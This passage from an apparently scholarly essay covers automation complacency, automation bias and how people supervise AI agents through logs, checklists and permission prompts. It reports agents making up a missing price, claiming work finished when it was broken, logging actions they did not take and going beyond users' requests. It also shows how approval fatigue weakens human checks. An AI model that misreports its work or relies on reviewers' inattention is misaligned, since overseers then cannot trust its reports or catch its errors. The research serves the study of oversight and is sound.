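| Average share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

Users' actual control seems to have risen along with their sense of control. When the automatic assistant coloured a whole spreadsheet instead of the cells that met a condition, the user had to undo the result and guess at a better request. Users undid something in about three-quarters of their attempts with the assistant. One participant said it felt as if the assistant "had a mind of its own".

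We cannot tell from the study how much of this came from automation and how much from mistakes. Khurana and colleagues built the automatic assistant to fail occasionally, as commercial ones did, and it struggled with requests that combined several operations. The guided assistant made errors too, but it used a more elaborate method to find relevant instructions. Six participants, most of them men who worked in computer science, still preferred full automation because it saved time. More participants might have preferred an automatic assistant that usually succeeded. They would also have had less reason to look at the individual steps, so they could have felt more in control while knowing less about what the assistant had done.

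## How trust leads people to check too little

Users notice some errors at once, such as an assistant colouring a whole spreadsheet by mistake. They catch many others only by comparing the system's output with something else, such as a gauge, a source or their own calculation. People often skip this check, even when they know the system can fail and the evidence of a failure is on the same screen.

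### The work that automation leaves to people

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In process plants, as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, the rest is often watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Automation makes both jobs hard to do well.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plant operators have traditionally had to keep a log so that they look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly positions on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart were a log of this kind.

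Taking over from an automatic system is difficult because skills fade without practice and the operator has lost track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't prepare this way. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously.

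When a computer is better at a task than the person supervising it, that person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject she doesn't know is in much the same position.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three ways automation can be used badly. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that would help. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a job without proper regard for how well people can do the remaining work, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

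False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers can produce many of them by ignoring how rare faults are. Suppose one in every 1,000 inspections has a fault. An alarm that catches every fault and sounds in only 1% of normal inspections will sound about 11 times per 1,000 inspections, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of 11, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

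### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information behind people's trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system has done and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. The owner of the heating app might trust it because the house has been warm every morning, because she knows that a thermostat controls the boiler, or because the manufacturer designed the app for houses like hers. Trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on performance alone.

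People also infer one kind of information about a system from another. If the house is always warm, the owner may conclude that the heating app's method is sound, although she has never seen it work in a hard frost. The display contributes to these inferences because it supplies much of what a user knows about the system.

Users' trust in a system can be right on average but wrong at a particular moment. Lee and See therefore add "specificity" to calibration, meaning how closely trust follows changes in a system's ability over time and differences between its functions. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers may have judged their GPS receiver's usual accuracy quite well, but they needed to trust it less from the moment it lost the satellite signal, and the display did little to help them notice the loss.

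Trust also changes slowly. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, and the effect then faded roughly exponentially:

remaining effect = initial effect × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the fault, and τ is a constant for how fast trust adjusts. If τ were 10 minutes, 37% of the lost trust would still be missing after 10 minutes and 14% after 20. Models of this kind accounted for 60–86% of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation.

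This gradual recovery makes sense if people keep observing the system, but people tend to monitor a system less once they trust it. Their trust can then go on growing while the system makes occasional errors that they do not see. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. If a fraction p of outputs are wrong, and a user checks a fraction c of them at random and assumes that the rest are right, then on average:

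apparent error rate = c × p

If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong and a user checks 20% of them, she finds errors in only 1% of all outputs, so the system appears to be wrong 1% of the time. If that reassures her and she starts checking 10%, the apparent rate falls to 0.5%. She could avoid this mistake by counting only the outputs she checked, since two errors in 40 checks still suggests a rate of 5%. The 1% and 0.5% figures assume that unchecked errors do not show up later, as a heating error would when the house got cold.

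Distrust can sustain itself too. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller cannot see that it has improved, which may be why trust in such controllers does not fully recover when they become reliable again.

How much people rely on a system depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. They tend to take manual control when they are confident in themselves and have little trust in the system, and to leave things to the system when the reverse is true. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. If the same holds for other systems, people will be slowest to stop using a faulty one in situations they know least about, where they most need to catch its mistakes.

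Using a system may even leave people with less of the knowledge they need to judge it. In *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) tested 1,055 people before and after they chose films or played a strategy game with a recommender's help. Adjustable controls lowered the final knowledge score by an estimated half a standard deviation in both tasks. Explanations lowered it in the game and perhaps in the film task, where the result was only marginally significant. The researchers had expected both features to help people learn. They did not measure whether people checked the recommendations, and a poor grasp of film ratings may do little harm. But a user who has learned less about a subject will find it harder to recognise bad advice on it.

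### Failures of steady and of changing automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation causes complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target aligned and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

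For some people, an automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting malfunctions that the routine missed than people in the alternating group.

In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks and no recent reason to watch the automation.

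The good results with a single task are compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were far more frequent than in a well-run plant. The main result was open to question because failures were so frequent and the participants were inexperienced, but according to Lee and See, later experiments found the same pattern with rare failures and with highly experienced pilots. Another experiment found that giving people ten minutes of manual control over the monitoring task substantially improved their detection of failures afterwards.

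In a 1993 study described by Lee and See, a trusting attitude did not predict who would miss failures. Participants completed a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency towards complacency. With constant automation, those who scored high detected 53.4% of failures and those who scored low 18.7%, the reverse of what the questionnaire should have predicted. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

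### Missed events and wrong advice

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared how people with and without an automated aid responded to the same events. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Following a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

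Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
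| Followed, of the six wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid still improved the overall score by about five events, because students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was worth having if all errors are equally serious, but students would have been better off without it if an error on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error (11.2 / 6.2). This break-even figure is approximate, partly because any response counted as noticing an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button.

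Overtrust cannot explain the average student's errors, because the students underestimated the aid. They believed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%.

Comparing students suggests a larger role for trust. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility followed more (0.66). However, the students answered these questions after the flights. Those who had caught more wrong instructions would naturally report more, so the first correlation could arise even if trust had no effect on checking.

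Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. They wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

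People may check a computer's work too little because they treat it as a colleague and make less effort, as they often do in a group. They may also defer to it as an authority. If shared responsibility is the problem, adding a second person might make it worse, though the second person should also catch some errors that the first misses. Skitka's group tested this with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, so either the second person had little effect or the two effects cancelled out.

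The same experiment also tested a few warnings. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Students who had learned about the two typical errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. This may be because an instruction can remind students of what they learned about errors, while nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event.

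### Attention as a common cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argues that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those they must do by hand. When the machine reports a fault, they may rely on its message instead of searching for themselves.

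The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Consistent with this, the lesson Skitka's students received reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but they still followed more than two in six.

Attention can also explain how the students relied too much on an aid whose reliability they underestimated. A student may believe that the aid is wrong one time in five, but this will not help if the student is busy following a target and does not think of it when an instruction appears. Trust may affect checking mainly through habit, by making it feel unnecessary, and this effect may have little to do with the percentage someone would write on a questionnaire.

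The number of errors doesn't show why students followed a wrong instruction from the aid. A student may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have read it correctly and believed the aid anyway. Only in the last case did the student misjudge which source to believe. A more noticeable gauge could help in the first two cases but would do little in the last.

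### When a look is worth its cost

People cannot check everything, so whether they check too little depends on what checking costs and what it can prevent. As with the explanations in the maze experiments, a look is worthwhile when the chance of an error (p) times the loss it would cause (L) exceeds the cost of looking (c):

p × L > c

If a check catches only a fraction d of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L. The value of d may be close to 1 when the check is a look at an independent gauge. On the *Royal Majesty*, comparing the chart with the GPS receiver could not reveal the fault that mattered (d was 0), because both used the same position.

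People decide whether to check an automated system based on how likely they think it is to make an error, and a display can lower that estimate without making the system safer. For example, a partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but its driver must supervise it and take over when it makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any ten seconds on a certain road the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an error that the driver must correct, and that an uncorrected error is 50,000 times as bad as having to watch the road for ten seconds.

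A car's dashboard shows a green steering wheel whenever automatic steering is on, even when the car misreads a lane marking. The driver thinks the symbol means that the car can see the lane, and she assumes it would go out before nine errors in ten. If she were right, the chance of an error while the symbol was green would be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the overall chance.

| | Chance of error in ten seconds | Expected loss from looking away | Cost of watching |
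|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| As the driver understands the symbol | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

She looks at her phone, which by this calculation would be the right choice if the symbol meant what she thinks it does. Watching the road is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 1 in 50,000, and the actual chance is five times that. Looking away would therefore be justified only if the symbol went out before more than 80% of errors, but it doesn't go out before any.

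Smooth driving can reassure her in the same way. In just under three hours, the car drives through 1,000 ten-second stretches. At its actual error rate, it has about a 90% chance of getting through all of them without a mistake. If it were ten times safer, as she believes, the chance would be 99%. Because these chances are so close, three faultless hours should hardly change her estimate of the car's safety, though they may make her feel much safer.

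The simple formula leaves out some reasons to keep watching. Watching prepares a driver to respond, as well as helping her notice errors. If she looks up only when the car swerves, she has to work out what is happening before she can act, as Bainbridge observed of operators who take over suddenly. An accident may also injure people outside the car. If L includes only the driver's own losses, she will watch too little even if she estimates the risk accurately.

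### Moray's objection

The same calculation can justify very little checking. Lee and See describe the human-factors researcher Neville Moray's argument that operators who seldom check reliable automation may be following the best possible strategy, which he called "eutactic" monitoring. Such operators balance the effort of checking against the probability of failure. They will miss some failures, or find them late, because checking often enough to catch every one would take more effort than it was worth.

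A simple model shows why. Suppose that a system fails at random λ times an hour, that each hour of unnoticed failure costs K, and that an operator looks every T hours at a cost of c per look. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is:

c/T + λ × K × T/2

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when:

T = √(2c / (λK))

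Suppose an hour of undetected failure is 100 times as bad as the effort of one check (c = 1, K = 100). If the system fails once every 50 hours, the operator should check it once an hour. If it improves to one failure every 5,000 hours, the best interval is ten hours, so failures that are 100 times rarer justify checking a tenth as often. The operator will then take five hours on average to find a failure, and an investigator who knows only about that failure may mistake the delay for neglect.

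This is a serious objection to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people detected fewer failures when the automation was steady, but that doesn't necessarily mean their monitoring was worse than optimal. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. In that model, unlike the simple one above, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so whether people are judged complacent can depend heavily on how a researcher defines the penalties.

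To show that people are complacent, researchers need to show that they check the automated task less often than they should. Researchers can record how often people check by tracking their eyes or making them open a window to see a reading. To calculate how often people should check, they need to know how often the system fails, how much harm a failure does, and how much time and effort a check takes. Asking people how often they expect the system to fail would help explain why they check too little, since someone who underestimates the failure rate needs different help from someone who knows the rate but forgets to look. Researchers need to make the same comparison when they study how often people approve an AI agent's permission prompts, because approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly everything is safe.

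Moray's objection has some force against Skitka's experiment. With 6% of instructions wrong, checking one was worthwhile only if glancing at the gauges was less than 6% of the trouble an error would cause. The students were busy and took part for course credit, so an error may not have mattered much to them. By their own estimate, however, about 18% of the instructions were wrong, which would make checking three times as valuable. The objection is weaker still for the pilots who shut down an engine. Shutting down an engine is serious, and the pilots themselves said that the message was not enough to justify it.

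A rational strategy also requires a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. Operators who lower their estimate because they have seen few failures, when they have hardly looked for any, are applying a sound strategy to a wrong estimate. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island and the smooth track on the *Royal Majesty*'s radar screen also lowered operators' estimates. One can therefore use Moray's argument to defend an operator who was misled by a display, but not to defend the display's design.

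### How often people question chatbots

Most of the experiments gave people a gauge or map they could check at a glance. Chatbot users often have nothing comparable, and to check an answer they may have to open a search engine or ask the chatbot another question. Biswas and Lin also used their collection of conversations, recorded between 2023 and 2025, to measure how often people visibly question what a chatbot tells them. Some users had shared their conversations publicly, and others had agreed to let researchers collect them.

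After each answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, a language model classified the user's next message as checking, challenging or accepting. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" Challenging meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction, and accepting meant carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest.

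This figure cannot show that people check too little, because Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a user questions 29. If she chooses them at random, she will question about six of the wrong answers and miss about 14. If she is good at judging when to be suspicious, she could question all 20 wrong answers while still questioning only 29 in total.

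The records also omit much of the checking and accepting that users do. They do not show whether someone clicked a link or searched the web, so a user who verified an answer elsewhere and carried on counts as accepting it. Biswas and Lin excluded answers that received no reply, including those that people read, believed and acted on. A reviewer agreed with the classifier on about nine in ten sampled messages it had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages it had missed.

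Some checks may catch few errors. "Are you sure?" takes almost no effort to type, but it asks the same system that produced the claim, so in the formula c is tiny and d may be small too. Asking for a source is more useful if the user then opens it.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This is roughly what we would expect if people question answers more when errors are easier to find. Errors in code are often easier to notice than weaknesses in writing because running the code reveals them. But the chatbots may also have been wrong more often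 on some topics than on others.

In these conversations, users checked and challenged answers somewhat more when the answers appealed to research or experts, although one might expect such appeals to discourage questioning. They also did so when answers included a web address. In an analysis that allowed for differences between platforms, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high after answers with a web address as after those without, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. Users may have found more to dispute when they could open a source, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with clickable sources would suggest. They may also have been sceptical already and asked for the links. The records cannot separate these explanations, and features of the answers were poor predictors of what users did next.

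People who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one that qualified, but most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Their estimates then ranged from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 8, depending on the length of the conversations and the method. Some conversations contained much more questioning than others, whether because of the user, the subject or the quality of the answers. The 25.5-point difference therefore doesn't show that catching one mistake puts users on their guard, although that would fit the experiments in which trust fell after a fault.

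## Supervising AI agents through logs, summaries and permission prompts

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or send messages. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can check it before acting on it, but an agent may have deleted a folder or placed an order by the time its user reads the result. Users therefore need to supervise the agent's work as well as judge the result.

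### What the supervisor can see

Most agents offer some combination of five displays.

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Decisions that come up along the way |
| Running log | Each action, often with reasons and screenshots | Things the agent failed to do, and whether each action had the effect described |
| Summary | The main steps and the result | Mistakes within a step |
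| Permission prompt | The next action | The action's effects, and the earlier steps that make it safe or unsafe |
| List of rules | What the user has allowed or forbidden | Whether the software enforces each rule, and which actions the rule covers |

Permission prompts usually contain less information than logs or summaries. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, mostly accompany file edits and plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains, so the prompt is the same whether the script is harmless or destructive. Of the 290 reports of file damage that the paper analysed,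 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects on files, and 80 involved automatic approval.

Logs contain more than most people can follow. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched an agent work to catch its mistakes, but participants mostly found the log illegible. One regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it. Another, who could not evaluate what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it."

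Agents can pass parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents, which work in the background, so some activity may not appear on the user's screen. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said it was impossible to perceive what the sub-agents were really doing. In a follow-up survey of 115 practitioners, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. These answers are compatible if people were rating how well they understood the results, which the interviewees felt surest about. The survey didn't test what practitioners knew, so it measures only how well they felt they understood their agents.

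### Errors that a detailed log did not reveal

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, can browse the web, run code, and work with files. It shows a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

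In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers counted a task as wrong only if the person and the agent together got it wrong.

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
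| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one pizza order that failed, the log misled the participant. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant believed it, but the cart, which was open in the browser beside the log, held only two. The log recorded what the agent was supposed to have done, much as the relief valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

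The recipe task failed mostly because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. A log lists only the actions an agent took, so a reader has to know the website to notice one it missed. In the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price in six of the attempts and made up an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed. One person decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

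### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were right. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

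Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but the mistakes usually occurred within a step, such as reading the wrong line on the right page.

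The third study tested a new display that combined the full log with the checklist, the assumptions and highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with a copy of the original display. Half the answers were wrong. The table's last column gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

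| | Original display | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time taken to judge, when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

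The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, although the interval for that effect includes zero. It did not help them find more errors. Judging by the paper's percentages and averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

More worryingly, the new display removed a difference in confidence that could have prompted people to look again. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.64 and 5.05). With the new display, they were about equally confident (4.82 and 4.71). The evidence is weak, because it rests on 22 missed errors and the calculation treats several judgments by the same person as independent. The published interval only just excludes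 zero, and the true one is probably wider.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They designed the marks to follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as completed still got a check mark. The checklist would therefore agree with the log even when the agent was wrong, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s chart agreed with its GPS receiver. Participants could also open the websites themselves, and many redid the task. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear among people who check less thoroughly.

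Watching an agent live also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents operating websites whose designs manipulate visitors, for instance with pre-ticked boxes. The agent avoided more of the manipulation when a person supervised it, but supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and some of the designs still worked.

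### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to these requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this tendency and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Users approved only 61% of the plans that Claude Code presented.

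An approval rate of 97% may be reasonable, since most commands are probably safe. The same users refuse plans more often. Plans use ordinary language and come up less often, which should make them easier to consider carefully. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, so plans would have a lower approval rate even if people read every prompt with equal care.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study to find out whether people were reading the prompts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who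 had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. In "auto mode", an automated check allows or blocks actions, so users see far fewer prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and this probably matters more than the company's motive. A destructive command in a test environment could not damage their own work, so they had little reason to read it. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed also gave prompts less attention when the agent ran in an isolated environment. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it could also arise if the testers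 who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts.

Even with these doubts, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval reveals about a command. As with the relief valve light, this depends on a likelihood ratio, here the chance that a user approves a dangerous command divided by the chance that she approves an ordinary one:

86.4% / 97% = 0.89

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approved command still has about a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. After 50 prompts the ratio is 95% / 97%, or 0.98, so approval provides almost no protection. This calculation combines testers with ordinary users, who may be more careful, so the true ratio could be lower. It would have to be much lower for a record of approvals to be evidence that someone had reviewed the agent's work.

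Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In its earlier article, Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The automated check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic concedes that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. The experiment tested how people use prompts under certain conditions, so it does not show how well a careful reviewer could do.

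### Less scrutiny with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory by comparing the early and late decisions of people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general.

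Reviewers might have correctly learned that the agents' code was good, but Yu and colleagues think this cannot fully explain the pattern, partly because requests also waited longer for review, which suggests that reviewers had too much work. Settling the question would require checking whether the code approved later contained more faults.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions, and 33.6% of them said they had become less careful over time. Just under half believed they read requests carefully, and about a fifth approved them by default.

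Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. These actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Their effects may not appear in the finished code, so a developer could read every line without learning that the agent had deleted something or sent it elsewhere. Only 20% kept or audited a record of what their agents did, although 41% often had agents report that they had finished when parts were missing or broken.

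Knowing about a security or privacy problem involving agents did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more prompts without close review. All of these data are self-reported.

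### More facts and a better arrangement

If prompts fail partly because they contain too little information, fuller prompts should lead to better decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what came before. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Misleading material the agent encounters causes it to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

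Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They saw one of four displays, with 20 people in each group.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
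| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display showed the instruction at the top and the consequence just above the buttons, in this case that the attachment, which came from raw invoice rows, would go to the auditor. It also highlighted the log entries that supported this, but did not show whether the action broke the rules.

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first display to the last. Of this drop, 22.5 points came from adding facts and 8.3 from rearranging them. The effect of adding facts is fairly secure. Its margin of error would be about 12 points if all the decisions were independent. Each person made several decisions, so the true margin could be wider, but it would have to be nearly twice as wide to include zero. The effect of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences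 between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8.

It is also unclear which of the added facts helped, because the third display introduced the log and the user's instruction together. Participants needed to read the instruction because they were reviewing someone else's task, whereas a real user might remember what she had asked for. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the chronological log and the same number with the rearranged version. A single sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain such a chain.

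Better displays take longer to read, which matters more when danger is rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that people behave as they did in the study. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the first display with the last would prevent about 0.31 unsafe actions, but it would take an extra 4.7 hours and lead people to refuse about 58 more safe requests. Ignoring those refusals, the better display would be worth using on every prompt only if an unsafe action did more damage than losing about 15 hours of work. Some actions could do that much damage, but most commands an agent runs could not. People would probably also become less attentive if they had to read hundreds of safe requests for each unsafe one, so errors may be more common in everyday use than in the study.

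### Rules instead of repeated prompts

Users can avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

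One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared |
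|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. They may have approved more than the others because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

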